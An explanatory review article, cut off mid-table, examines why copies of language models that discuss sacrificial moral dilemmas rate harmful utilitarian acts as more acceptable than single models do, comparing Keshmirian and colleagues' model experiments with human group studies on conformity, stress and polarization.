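# Why groups of language models give more utilitarian verdicts on moral dilemmas than single models

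## Moral dilemmas, how verdicts are measured, and three possible explanations

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one or a few people would prevent greater harm to others. For example, a doctor learns that a patient plans to infect other people with a deadly disease, has no legal way to stop the patient, and considers poisoning the patient. When copies of a language model discuss cases like this, they tend to rate the harmful act as more acceptable than the same model does alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (NeurIPS 2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues found this increase in all six models they tested when the harm was direct and hands-on, but no significant change when it was indirect.

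They call the rise a "utilitarian boost". A more neutral name is the "utilitarian shift". It is the rise in endorsement of utilitarian options from the solo condition, where a model judges a dilemma by itself, to the group condition, where it judges after a discussion.

### Utilitarian and deontological verdicts

Classical utilitarianism holds that one should always act to produce the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Deontological theories hold that moral rules, such as the rule against killing, limit what one may do even to achieve a better total outcome. Gawronski, Ng and Dale explain in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments* that psychologists call a judgment characteristically utilitarian when it supports the act that maximizes well-being for the larger number, and characteristically deontological when it conforms to a relevant moral norm. Approving of the poisoning is therefore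 a utilitarian verdict, and disapproving of it is a deontological one, whatever moral theory the judge holds, if any.

Kahane and Shackel, in *Methodological Issues in the Scientific Study of Moral Judgement*, warn that a verdict can conform to utilitarianism in one case without showing that the person believes the theory. Nearly all deontologists accept that the rule against killing gives way once enough lives are at stake, and many would permit killing one innocent person to save a thousand. Somebody who would kill one to save five may simply set the threshold lower than most people do. One test is to ask whether they would still kill one to save only two, as a strict utilitarian should. But even someone who says yes might make other exceptions that a utilitarian cannot accept on principle. They might refuse to lie or break a promise for the greater good, give their own family's welfare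 priority over that of strangers, or refuse to kill one person to make a whole universe ecstatically happy.

Endorsing the utilitarian option in these dilemmas also means rejecting the deontological one, so a single answer isn't enough to tell why a person chose it. Gawronski and colleagues give the example of people who score high on measures of psychopathy. These people give more utilitarian verdicts than others, but this is more likely because they object less to causing harm than because they care unusually about the general welfare. The utilitarian option also usually requires acting, while the deontological option requires only not acting, so a general readiness to act can be mistaken for a moral view. Psychologists have built a statistical tool, the CNI model, to separate the effects of concern for outcomes, weak objection to harm and readiness to act.

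All of this also applies to language models. When a model rates the poisoning higher after a discussion, its answer has changed, but we need other kinds of evidence to tell whether anything broader has changed.

### Direct and indirect harm

The distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas goes back to *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001), which started from two cases that philosophers had long argued over. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can save them by diverting the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save them is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him and stop the trolley. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of the push, although each kills one person to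 save five.

Greene and colleagues proposed that emotion accounts for the difference, since the thought of pushing someone to his death is more upsetting than the thought of hitting a switch. To test this with brain scans, they needed many dilemmas resembling each case, so they had coders sort a set of dilemmas by three criteria. A dilemma counted as personal if the act could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm, if the harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group, and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. All other moral dilemmas counted as impersonal. The switch case meets the first two criteria but not the third, because the trolley was already going to kill somebody. Greene and colleagues describe the person at the switch as having "edited" the harm rather than "authored" it.

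Greene and colleagues offered this distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas as a "first cut", and it has not held up especially well. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) describes the criteria as a guess that the team made because they needed two large sets of cases, and that they expected to replace or substantially revise before long. A worse problem is that many dilemmas in the battery do not set better consequences against a duty. Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas by the considerations on each side, and only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones were classified as having this conflict. In one of the others, a young architect wonders whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. The dilemma is personal by all three criteria, but approving of the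 killing would not be a utilitarian verdict, because it serves no greater good. Greene has since conceded that one of the 2001 findings, a difference in response times, was an artifact of items like this. Any experiment that borrows from the battery has the same problem unless someone screens the items first.

Keshmirian and colleagues separate personal from impersonal dilemmas by how direct the harm is. Their poster gives the doctor's case in a personal version, where the doctor poisons the patient, and an impersonal one, where the doctor presses a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life. The override would arguably also count as personal by the 2001 criteria of Greene and colleagues, since it kills a particular patient and doesn't deflect an existing threat onto them. So "impersonal" in the work on models can mean little more than "at the press of a button", and the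 distinction may not be quite the one Greene and colleagues had in mind.

### Two scales from 1 to 7

The basic measure in the experiments on models is how acceptable a model rates the choice that causes harm but produces the best overall outcome. Keshmirian and colleagues used a scale on which 1 means completely unacceptable, 4 means neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and 7 means completely acceptable. A utilitarian shift is a move up this scale, so a model that goes from 2 to 3 has shifted even though it still rates the act as unacceptable.

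The word "acceptable" also doesn't distinguish acts that are merely permitted from acts that are required, a point Kahane and Shackel make about "appropriate", the word in Greene's experiments. A 7 could come from someone who thinks the doctor may either poison the patient or refuse to, or from a utilitarian who thinks the doctor must poison the patient because that brings about the best outcome. Differences in wording can also affect the results. Kahane and Shackel cite an experiment from 2006 in which 69% of answers to dilemmas like the footbridge case called the act wrong, which suggests that the other 31% regarded it as permissible, but only 8% said they would do it.

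Dilemmas of this kind also leave out half of utilitarianism, arguably the more important half. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) distinguish two ways utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people as a means to a greater good. Impartial beneficence is the view that we should care equally about everyone's welfare, including strangers', even when this requires great personal sacrifice. The footbridge case tests only instrumental harm. Pushing the stranger requires no material sacrifice, and nobody on the track is a friend or relative whose life must be weighed equally with a stranger's.

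To measure the two separately, Kahane and colleagues drew up a questionnaire, the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (2018). It has nine statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence; one of them, in paraphrase, is that it is wrong to keep money one does not really need when it could go to causes that would do others a great deal of good. The other four concern instrumental harm; one is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is necessary to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. Each part has its own average rating. The two averages were independent among ordinary people but closely correlated among moral philosophers.

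The scale can show whether a group that shifts toward utilitarian verdicts has become more impartial or only more tolerant of harm. Kahane and colleagues designed it to measure fairly stable differences between people, and they say it does not measure a passing episode of utilitarian thinking. Giving it to a language model before and after a conversation is a new use, and its two parts may not be independent in models as they are in people.

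### What happens when models "discuss"

In the discussion, copies of one model take turns under different names. The first copy receives the dilemma and writes a message that ends in a score. The experimenters' software adds the message to a transcript and sends the dilemma and the transcript to the next copy, which adds its own message and score, and so on around the group. The software resends everything each turn because a language model keeps no memory between turns. Although the copies are identical, they can disagree, because the software normally picks each word with some randomness and because later copies respond to earlier messages.

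In the experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues, pairs and groups of three went through six rounds of this. In the prompt for each turn, the researchers set the goal of reaching a group consensus on how acceptable the decision was, asked for a detailed contribution, and told the model to adjust its opinion if the arguments so far warranted that. In the solo prompt, they presented the dilemma and asked for a detailed private argument with a score, without mentioning a partner or consensus or including earlier scores. The two conditions therefore differ in more than the presence of another speaker.

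A discussion also differs from pooling separate answers. Suppose the same model rates a dilemma three times, with no contact between the runs, and gives ratings of 2, 3 and 4. The average is 3, and more runs will only bring the average closer to the model's usual solo rating, so averaging cannot produce a shift, though majority voting can. If a model approves of an act in 60% of solo runs, a majority of three independent runs will approve in about 65% of cases (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). When the mean rating changes after a discussion, something in the exchange must have caused the change.

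During the discussion, each copy gives its score to partners it has been instructed to agree with, so a rise in public scores might be mere compliance. Keshmirian and colleagues therefore ended each discussion with a private rating. They gave each copy the transcript again and asked it to reflect on it, then give an argument and a score on the assumption that the others would not see them. If private ratings fell back to the solo level, compliance would be the natural explanation. If they stayed high, the explanation would have to be deeper, though perhaps not much deeper, because the privacy consists only of a sentence in the prompt. The copy still sees the whole transcript, including the scores it gave in public, and that text can influence it even without an audience.

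### Reasoning, norm relaxation and conversational artifact

The explanation most favorable to the models is that discussion improves their reasoning. A second model may raise considerations that the first missed, such as how many people the patient would infect, and the ratings may change because those considerations are good ones. This idea has some support outside ethics. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites work in which debate between two models substantially improved factual accuracy. If better reasoning explains the shift, ratings after a discussion should follow outcomes more closely than solo ratings do, rising when the harm saves many people and staying the same or falling when it saves few or none.

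This explanation is incomplete, because better reasoning could just as easily lower ratings, for instance if the second speaker pointed out that the doctor might be mistaken about the patient's plans. Its supporters have to explain why the new considerations so often support doing the harm. Also, paying closer attention to outcomes is better reasoning only if outcomes deserve the extra weight, which a deontologist would dispute.

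Another possible explanation is norm relaxation, in which the rule against killing has less influence on the rating while outcomes count for no more than before. One copy might write that the doctor had no good options, the other might agree, and they might stop mentioning the rule. If this explanation is right, ratings should rise even for rule-breaking acts that do no good on balance. For example, pushing the unpleasant boss off the building should look somewhat more acceptable after a discussion. A greater readiness to act would have the same effect on that case, so a fair test also needs cases in which the rule requires action. In those cases, a weaker rule should make acting seem less necessary, whereas a greater readiness to act should make it more attractive.

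Or the shift may be an artifact of the conversation's format rather than a result of the considerations raised. The request for consensus, the number of turns, the visible scores and a habit of agreeing with whoever spoke last could all push ratings in one direction even if no model made a good argument. If so, dropping the request for consensus or cutting the number of rounds should shrink the shift, even if the dilemmas and the main arguments stay the same. In a control condition called self-debate, a single model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own answer. This can test whether a longer exchange is enough to raise ratings or whether a partner is needed. It is less useful for separating artifact from reasoning, because a model working alone may also think of new considerations when it revises.

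These explanations can be true together. Reasoning and norm relaxation describe what changes in the judgment, whereas the artifact explanation describes what in the set-up causes the change, so a request for consensus could itself weaken the rule. Within a single discussion, one copy might raise a sound point about the number of people at risk, after which both copies repeat it in every round and raise their scores each time. The first increase would then be due to reasoning and the later ones would be an artifact, but the final rating would not show how much each contributed. Different models may also shift for different reasons, in which case an average over all of them might not describe any of them well.

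## Experiments with human groups

Psychologists found the utilitarian shift in people before anyone looked for it in language models. For *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) ran two experiments in which people judged moral dilemmas alone, then in small groups, then alone again. The groups approved of breaking a rule for the greater good slightly more than their members had beforehand. When the members judged alone again, their approval returned to its original level in one experiment and fell partway back in the other. Keshmirian later led the NeurIPS study of language models, which has a similar title and design.

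### The face-to-face experiment

In the face-to-face experiment, 73 native Germans met in a Munich laboratory in 16 groups of four or five. They read 16 scenarios, eight of them from the battery by Greene and colleagues. The researchers wrote the other eight because the utilitarian option in that battery always requires acting and always involves killing somebody. In one scenario, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet because publishing it would sink a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. In every scenario the character chose the utilitarian option, and the text confirmed that the expected benefit followed. Participants rated how acceptable the choice was on a scale from 1 to 7, much like the one Keshmirian later used with models.

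Each person first rated all 16 scenarios privately. Each group then discussed eight of them and had three minutes to agree on a single rating for each. The selection varied between groups. Finally, everyone rated all 16 privately again. The eight scenarios a group had not discussed served as a control for the effect of seeing a dilemma twice.

Group ratings averaged 4.25 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the average of about 3.99 that members gave the same scenarios privately before discussing them. In the study's statistical model, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.45 times as high for groups as for individuals (p = 0.0007). Ratings rose both in scenarios where the character acted and in those where the character did nothing, so a greater readiness to act can't fully explain the increase.

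The increase disappeared when the members rated the scenarios alone again. Their ratings were almost identical to those they had given before the discussions, whether or not the group had discussed the scenario. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 16 times more likely if private judgments had not changed than if they had.

### Why the authors infer conformity

Keshmirian and colleagues registered two opposing predictions before collecting data. Earlier research suggested that people trust those who refuse to sacrifice anyone, so participants who wanted to look good might make their groups less utilitarian. Alternatively, discussion might improve people's reasoning and make the groups more utilitarian. In that case, members should have stayed more utilitarian when they were alone again, because the arguments would still be sound.

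Neither prediction came true. The paper concludes that members agreed to group ratings that they didn't privately hold. Psychologists call this normative conformity, which means going along with others in public while keeping one's own opinion. In informational conformity, people treat the views of others as evidence and change their minds, so the later private ratings should have moved toward the group's rating.

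But conformity explains only why the increase disappeared, not why it occurred. People who go along with their group should end up near the group's existing average, and group ratings did follow the members' earlier ratings quite closely. Conformity could just as easily have lowered the ratings. Something else must have made the groups more utilitarian, and the authors suggest it was a reduction in stress.

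### Stress and shared responsibility

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people feel bad about approving of a broken rule, and feel less bad in a group. They cite experiments in which people expecting to speak in public gave fewer utilitarian verdicts, and others in which people who had taken lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, gave more. They also cite evidence that people lie more in groups. When researchers asked some of these people why, they mentioned feeling less responsible rather than wanting to benefit their partners. Sharing a decision also reduces the regret that people expect to feel about it. On this account, the relief lasts only as long as the group does, which would explain why the members' ratings fell back. Keshmirian and colleagues acknowledge that they had not registered this hypothesis in advance.

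They tested it more directly in an experiment with 70 people, who met in 15 groups over Zoom. The participants judged eight of the earlier scenarios and filled in a ten-item anxiety questionnaire after each stage. The average rating rose from 3.87 when participants judged alone to 4.11 in groups (p = 0.035), and anxiety fell by about 3.7 points.

The paper counts this as a replication, but the later private ratings are less clear than before. They averaged 4.01, which is neither significantly higher than the original 3.87 nor significantly lower than the group's 4.11, and the test of the second difference had only 62% power. Taken at face value, these averages mean that more than half of the increase remained after the discussion ended. The claim that members' own judgments did not change therefore depends mostly on the face-to-face experiment.

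The anxiety scores also fit poorly with the stress account. Anxiety fell by another 3.5 points in the final private stage, so participants were calmest when they were alone again. If being calm makes people more utilitarian, their ratings should have been highest then. The authors suggest that the calming effect of the discussion carried over, but they don't explain why it no longer affected the ratings. Another possibility is that people relax as an experiment goes on. The data can't rule this out because nobody answered the questionnaire three times without taking part in a discussion.

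I would also expect shared responsibility to matter less here than in the experiments on lying.

People who lie in a group share the blame for something they did themselves. These participants, however, were judging a decision that a fictional character had already made, so at most they shared responsibility for the verdict.

Keshmirian and colleagues also considered whether people favored the utilitarian option in order to seem competent. They found no relationship between a group's ratings and how logical, confident or leader-like its members thought they had appeared, and they treat this as ruling out the explanation. That conclusion is too strong for data from 15 groups. The Bayes factors for these traits were mostly between 0.57 and 0.75, where a value of 1 means the data favor neither side.

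If relief from stress explains the shift in people, the shift in language models needs either a different explanation or an argument that something in a model functions like stress.

### Who is in the group, and how connected they feel

An earlier study by another team, *"Me" versus "We" in Moral Dilemmas* (Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern. It asked 221 people to decide on ten dilemmas, first individually and then in small groups. The groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less utilitarian than their most utilitarian member. The Munich groups fell in the same range. When they met face to face, the highest individual score in a group averaged 4.76, compared with a group rating of 4.25.

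Group composition also mattered. Groups with more utilitarian members made more utilitarian choices, while groups whose members were more divided made fewer. Curşeu and colleagues found no significant effect of majority influence, but minorities did have an effect, which depended on how they differed from the rest of the group. What the researchers call cognitive dissent made groups more utilitarian, and normative deviance made them less so. These findings fit poorly with the idea that everyone simply yields to the majority. But the researchers did not ask participants for their own opinions after the discussion, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone was persuaded.

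Some of the shift in group experiments may come from feeling connected to others, rather than from discussing the dilemma. In *Feeling Socially Connected Increases Utilitarian Choices in Moral Dilemmas*, Lucas and Livingston (2014) made people feel connected in ways unrelated to the dilemma, using live social interactions in two studies and a recall task in a third. In all three, people who felt connected were more willing to harm one person directly to save five.

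Keshmirian and colleagues tested this in their online experiment and found no evidence that groups whose members felt more connected gave more utilitarian ratings. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Lucas and Livingston manipulated connection, whereas Keshmirian's team only measured how much it varied among 15 groups that had all just talked.

### A compromise that looks like a utilitarian shift

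*Compromising on Moral Issues*, a 2025 conference talk by Germar, reports two preregistered studies with evidence against the utilitarian shift. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and alone again. Unlike in the Munich experiments, they rated how acceptable and how morally required both the utilitarian and the deontological option were. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less required. Germar describes this as settling on the least common denominator among the members.

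Suppose one person thinks the doctor must poison the infectious patient and another thinks the doctor must not. They are unlikely to agree on what the doctor must do, but they may well agree that either choice would be understandable. Their separate ratings of the poisoning, 7 and 1, averaged 4, but together they might accept a 5 for it and also give a 5 to refusing. The group would then be more permissive, but it would not favor poisoning the patient over refusing.

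Keshmirian and colleagues asked people, and later models, to rate only the utilitarian choice. Groups that judged every choice more leniently would also appear more utilitarian on this measure, so the ratings can't separate a preference for better outcomes from a general softening of judgment. Asking about the refusal as well would be an easy way to distinguish the two. Some evidence does point to a preference for better outcomes. Using a different method, Rokosz and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments by Individuals and Groups* that groups are more sensitive to consequences than individuals are.

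### When discussion does change private judgments

Germar also found that group judgments changed what people thought afterwards. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) found the same in *The Emergence of Moral Alignment within Human Groups Is Facilitated by Interbrain Synchrony*. They analyzed 47 groups of four at the University of Haifa, who rated ten trolley-type dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 8. As in Munich, each person gave a private rating before and after the discussion, with a group rating in between.

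To measure persuasion, the researchers calculated how much the distance between each member's private rating and the group's rating shrank after the discussion. A member who started at 3, joined in a group rating of 6 and ended at 5 had moved two points closer. On average the distance fell by about half, and the spread of opinion within groups also shrank. The researchers also scanned participants' brains and found that members moved closer to the consensus when activity in one frontal region was more synchronized between them. However, this effect was small, only just significant (p = 0.048), and appeared in only one of the two blood-oxygen signals they analyzed.

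Timing may account for much of the difference from Munich. The Haifa participants gave their private ratings right after each discussion, when the group's rating was fresh in their minds, whereas the Munich participants finished all their discussions first. The two teams also measured different things. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory counted movement toward the consensus in either direction, so their result doesn't show whether anyone became more utilitarian. It might still be compatible with the online Munich data, in which the group rating was 0.24 points above the members' average. If members moved halfway toward the group rating, their own average would rise by about 0.12, and it rose by 0.14.

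An experiment on dividing money offers a clearer case of persuasion. In *Social Deliberation Systematically Shifts Resource Allocation Decisions* (Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda, 2021), 322 participants chose how to distribute money among three strangers. The utilitarian option had the largest total, and a typical one paid 200, 1,350 and 1,950 yen. Another option was the most equal, and a third, which economists call the maximin option, gave the most to whoever received the least. Participants made 40 such choices alone. Some then discussed a few of the problems in pairs while others thought about them by themselves, and everyone made the 40 choices again.

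People who had talked to a partner chose the maximin option more often and the equal one less often. Those who had reflected alone did not change in this way. *Deliberation Enhances Endorsements of the "Maximin" Allocation* (Ueshima and Kameda, 2019), a poster on the same experiments, adds that the change spread to problems the pairs had never discussed. The change was still present five months later among participants in a follow-up.

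People changed their choices more when their conversation went back and forth between the lowest payment and the inequality of the payments. Mentioning the poorest recipient did not by itself predict a change. The authors think that some participants had chosen equality out of habit when they really cared about the poorest person, and that comparing the two made them notice.

These results show that when discussion gives people a reason they accept, the effect can outlast the conversation and carry over to new cases. Keshmirian and colleagues cite this work in arguing that the short-lived shift in their own Munich experiments did not come from reasoning. The money-division experiments also show that discussion does not inherently favor the largest total. But nobody had to break a rule or hurt anyone to choose the utilitarian division, so the experiments provide little evidence about how discussion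 affects people's commitment to the rule against killing.

### Other people's verdicts without their arguments

People may also change their answers when they learn what others think but hear no reasons. *Shocking Study Shows How Group Pressure Can "Be a Very Dangerous Weapon"* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by the psychologist Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues with 120 Polish participants. Those in the experimental group joined a Zoom call with four actors posing as fellow participants, who all gave the same scripted answer. One dilemma was about torturing the son of a suspected terrorist to prevent a bombing. In half of the test dilemmas, these participants endorsed the sacrifice significantly more often than people who answered alone.

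The actors in that experiment always favored the same side, so it shows that a group can push people toward utilitarian verdicts, not that groups tend to. An earlier experiment suggested that people conform to deontological majorities but not to utilitarian ones, which would make groups less utilitarian over time. However, Alokuzay, Blümel and colleagues failed to reproduce this asymmetry in three experiments with 702 participants, reported in *Effects of Moral Orientation on Fusion with the Group and Member Valuation*. So far, conformity doesn't seem to make either kind of verdict more likely in general.

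People's moral judgments may depend on how certain others seem, as well as on how many hold each view. The preregistered experiment in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Participants saw how opinion was divided and how certain each side was, but not either side's reasons. Those in the minority weakened their judgment less often when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. The dilemmas were everyday disputes about matters such as money, food and children, and people may be less willing to change their views about killing.

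### Does group polarization predict the shift?

*Group Influence*, a textbook chapter co-written by the psychologist David Myers, describes how James Stoner found in 1961 that groups recommended riskier choices to fictional characters than their members did individually. Researchers reproduced this "risky shift" in a dozen countries. Later work showed that discussion doesn't consistently favor risk. It strengthens whatever view a group's members already lean toward, including caution, a tendency called group polarization. The utilitarian shift might likewise depend on members' initial leanings.

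Two explanations for group polarization have held up. Most of the arguments in a discussion favor the side most members already take, so each member hears new reasons for a view they already hold. People also want the others to like them, and may state a stronger opinion once they find that the group agrees with them. Seeing other people's positions produces a small amount of polarization even without discussion.

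Polarization predicts that groups will become more utilitarian about acts their members already tend to accept, and less utilitarian about acts they tend to reject. It doesn't predict the overall result in Munich, where the average rating rose both face to face and online. Members' private ratings averaged 3.99 and 3.87 respectively, at or just below the neutral point of 4, so polarization alone should have left the average about the same or lowered it slightly. Polarization could still have affected particular dilemmas. The close relationship between members' earlier ratings and the group's rating doesn't settle this, because simple averaging would also produce it.

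Other studies do find polarization in moral judgment. Germar's groups moved further toward the side that most of their members started on. Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) reanalyzed the Haifa data in *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, separating discussions in which all four members started on the same side from those in which they were divided. Private ratings moved an average of 0.19 points closer to the nearest end of the scale after like-minded discussions and 0.19 points away from it after mixed ones.

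Only 98 of the 422 discussions were among like-minded people, as one might expect in groups of four formed at random. Both sides of the argument came up in about 75% of discussions when the members were split two against two, but in only 60% when one person disagreed with the other three.

Copies of a single language model will often agree more closely at the start than four strangers do, so polarization is a more plausible explanation for the models' shift. If polarization is the cause, copies that rate an act below 4 when alone should rate it even lower after discussion. A rise would count against polarization.

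### Small samples and imaginary victims

The Munich experiments had 143 participants in 31 groups. The number of groups matters most for a claim about groups, because members of a group hear the same arguments and agree on one answer, so their responses aren't independent tests of the effect of discussion. The researchers also chose the eight online scenarios by the size of the effect each had shown face to face. If they chose those with the largest effects, the online result is weaker evidence about dilemmas in general. Even so, the increase was slightly smaller online than face to face.

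The participants were mostly young. Their average age was about 25 in both Munich experiments, and more than half of the Haifa sample was under 22. Three minutes of discussion among strangers may also be too short for anyone to change their mind. In a longer discussion, private judgments might have changed more, or the group's judgments might have become less utilitarian again.

The effect of using imaginary dilemmas is harder to judge. Alokuzay and colleagues compared hypothetical dilemmas with ones taken from real life and found no significant difference in how much people favored groups that shared their moral outlook. But participants judged both kinds of dilemma without having to live with the results, and real consequences would be most likely to change influences such as stress and shared responsibility. Members of a hospital committee that approved a harmful act might share the guilt,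 but they might also fear being blamed together.

The Munich scenarios also confirmed that each sacrifice had brought the expected benefit. In an actual case, somebody could object that the plan might not work, or that a less harmful one might achieve the same thing. Discussing these doubts might make a group less willing to approve the harm, even if its members cared just as much about the outcome.

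## The main experiment: six models judging alone and in groups

Keshmirian and colleagues kept the seven-point scale, the small groups and the private rating at the end when they moved from people to language models. Two changes affect how to interpret the results. In Munich, the same person rated a dilemma before and after the discussion, but a model's solo ratings come from separate runs without discussion. The Munich groups also had to agree on one rating, whereas each copy of a model gives its own, and the discussion lasts six rounds whether or not the copies agree.

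The study has two main versions. A full text from July 2025 describes the methods, and a later conference poster repeats some of its figures and revises others.

### The models and the procedure

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and five open models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3 and QwQ are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All six came out between September 2024 and April 2025. Newer models have since superseded them and may behave differently.

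Keshmirian and colleagues argue that an effect found in six models is unlikely to come from any particular training data, but half of the models come from one team, which weakens the argument.

Over six rounds, a pair produces 12 public scores and a triad 18, in addition to the private ratings. The methods section reports three repetitions of each trial, but an appendix on the solo ratings mentions ten. The researchers collected 51,090 ratings in all. They discarded 289 that were not numbers or fell outside the scale, and rounded 1,258 fractional ones, such as 3.5, to whole numbers.

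The main dilemmas come from the battery by Greene and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the personal items set better consequences against a duty. Keshmirian and colleagues call their dilemmas "sacrificial" in the poster, which suggests they left some items out, but they don't explain in either version how they chose them. If they kept items like the unpleasant boss, part of any rise in the ratings would have nothing to do with the greater good.

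The July text also mentions a set of non-moral scenarios, meant to detect any general tendency to give higher or lower scores, but unfortunately it reports no estimate for them. A rise in those scores too would have suggested that discussion simply inflates ratings.

### From ratings to log-odds

Ratings from 1 to 7 have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Keshmirian and colleagues therefore used an ordinal regression, which relies only on the order. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Slightly rearranged, their equation is:

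log [ P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k) ] = β × Group − κₖ + u

Here Y is the rating and k, which runs from 1 to 6, is a cut on the rating scale. The left side is the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) that a rating is above the cut. Group is 0 for a solo rating and 1 for a rating from a group. The threshold κₖ reflects how rare ratings above that cut are, and u adjusts for the particular dilemma and for the repetition. The coefficient of interest, β, is the change in log-odds from the solo to the group condition. Using the same β for all six cuts means assuming that discussion multiplies the odds of a 2 or higher by the same factor as the odds of a 7.

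The team pooled all six models and both kinds of dilemma and estimated β at 0.31 (standard error 0.046). Raising e to the power 0.31 gives 1.36, so the odds of a rating above any given cut were about 1.36 times as high in groups as alone. Suppose 30% of solo ratings for some dilemma reach 4 or more. The odds are then 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.36 gives 0.58, which means about 37% of group ratings would reach 4 or more.

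In the face-to-face Munich experiment, the odds were 1.45 times as high for groups of people as for individuals. By this measure, the average shift in models is about as large as the shift in people, or slightly smaller.

### Direct and indirect harm gave different results

According to the poster by Keshmirian and colleagues, β was 0.64 for personal dilemmas and −0.02 for impersonal ones. In the example above, a β of 0.64 would raise 30% to 45%, while −0.02 would leave it at about 30%. The overall figure of 0.31 is almost exactly halfway between the two, so it doesn't describe either kind of dilemma well.

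The impersonal result suggests that any average shift is small. Its standard error is 0.054, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.08. Taken at face value, that means 30% would become between 27% and 32% after a discussion. Individual models could still have moved in opposite directions, because the result pools them.

The two versions of the study report slightly different shifts on the personal dilemmas. In the July text, the shift is 0.59 overall, 0.71 for pairs and 0.57 for triads, with no significant difference between the two group sizes. In the poster, the figures are 0.64, 0.74 and 0.55. In both versions, adding a third participant did not increase the shift. This counts somewhat against the idea that ratings rise with every additional message, because triads exchanged 50% more messages than pairs.

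### How much each model shifted

All six models shifted upward, but by very different amounts. The first column below appears in both versions of the study, and the other two are calculated from it in the same way as before.

| Model | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | If 30% of solo ratings reach a level, the share in groups is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 59% |
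| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 43% |

GPT-4.1 is a partial exception, because its shift was significant in triads but not in pairs. According to a footnote on the poster, the shift also appeared in groups of four, which neither version otherwise describes. Keshmirian and colleagues write in the final abstract that all models rated violations as more acceptable in groups, but for GPT-4.1 that claim depends on the larger groups.

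The figures by model are also hard to reconcile with the pooled ones, because they average 0.94, well above the pooled 0.64 for personal dilemmas. The pooled regression does not account for some models giving higher solo ratings than others, which would shrink its estimate slightly, but probably not by a third. Neither version states exactly which dilemmas and group sizes went into the table. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the individual numbers.

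Keshmirian and colleagues found that when the models rated personal dilemmas alone, QwQ had the highest average, 3.56, and GPT-4.1 the lowest, 2.66. Gemma 3 came second, and the remaining three were statistically indistinguishable. The gap between QwQ and GPT-4.1 is 2.13 in log-odds, more than three times the pooled effect of discussion. For anyone concerned about how utilitarian a model's advice is, the choice of model is probably the first thing to consider.

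The same gap allows a rough conversion from log-odds to points on the scale. If 2.13 corresponds to 0.9 points, then 0.64 corresponds to a bit more than a quarter of a point, and Gemma's 1.65 to about 0.7. The Munich groups rated the scenarios about a quarter of a point higher than their members had. Discussion therefore mostly makes models reject direct harm less firmly, but doesn't lead them to endorse it.

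### Polarization and drift toward the middle

Every model's solo average for personal dilemmas was below 4, so group polarization should have lowered the ratings further, but they rose. Polarization might still occur in individual dilemmas where a model finds the proposed action acceptable from the start, but only a dilemma-by-dilemma analysis could show this.

A more worrying possibility is that discussion pulls ratings toward the middle of the scale, whatever the dilemma is about. A copy that starts at 2 can fall by only one point but can rise by five. If each message adds a qualification that makes an extreme score look less appropriate, low ratings will rise even if the models give no more weight to outcomes. This could also explain why impersonal dilemmas showed no shift, if models already rated those close to 4. The July text and the poster don't rule this out, because they don't give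 solo averages for the impersonal dilemmas.

The differences between models are some evidence that ratings were not drifting toward the middle. If they were, the model that started lowest should have risen most, but GPT-4.1 started lowest and rose least, while Gemma 3 started second highest and rose most. Six models are too few to settle the question.

### Harm by acting and harm by doing nothing

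Keshmirian and colleagues also gave the models a separate set of dilemmas, some about actions and others about omissions. In an omission dilemma, somebody allows a harm by doing nothing, and this has some benefit. For example, a person hides a partner's betrayal from a close friend, which preserves the relationship but wrongs the friend. The human groups in Munich had become more accepting of both kinds.

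The models did not. The July text reports these shifts in log-odds:

| Model | Action dilemmas | Omission dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.45 (not significant) | −1.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 (not significant) | −1.92 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.23 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 | 1.59 | 0.47 (borderline, p = 0.050) |
| QwQ | 1.59 | 0.33 (not significant) |

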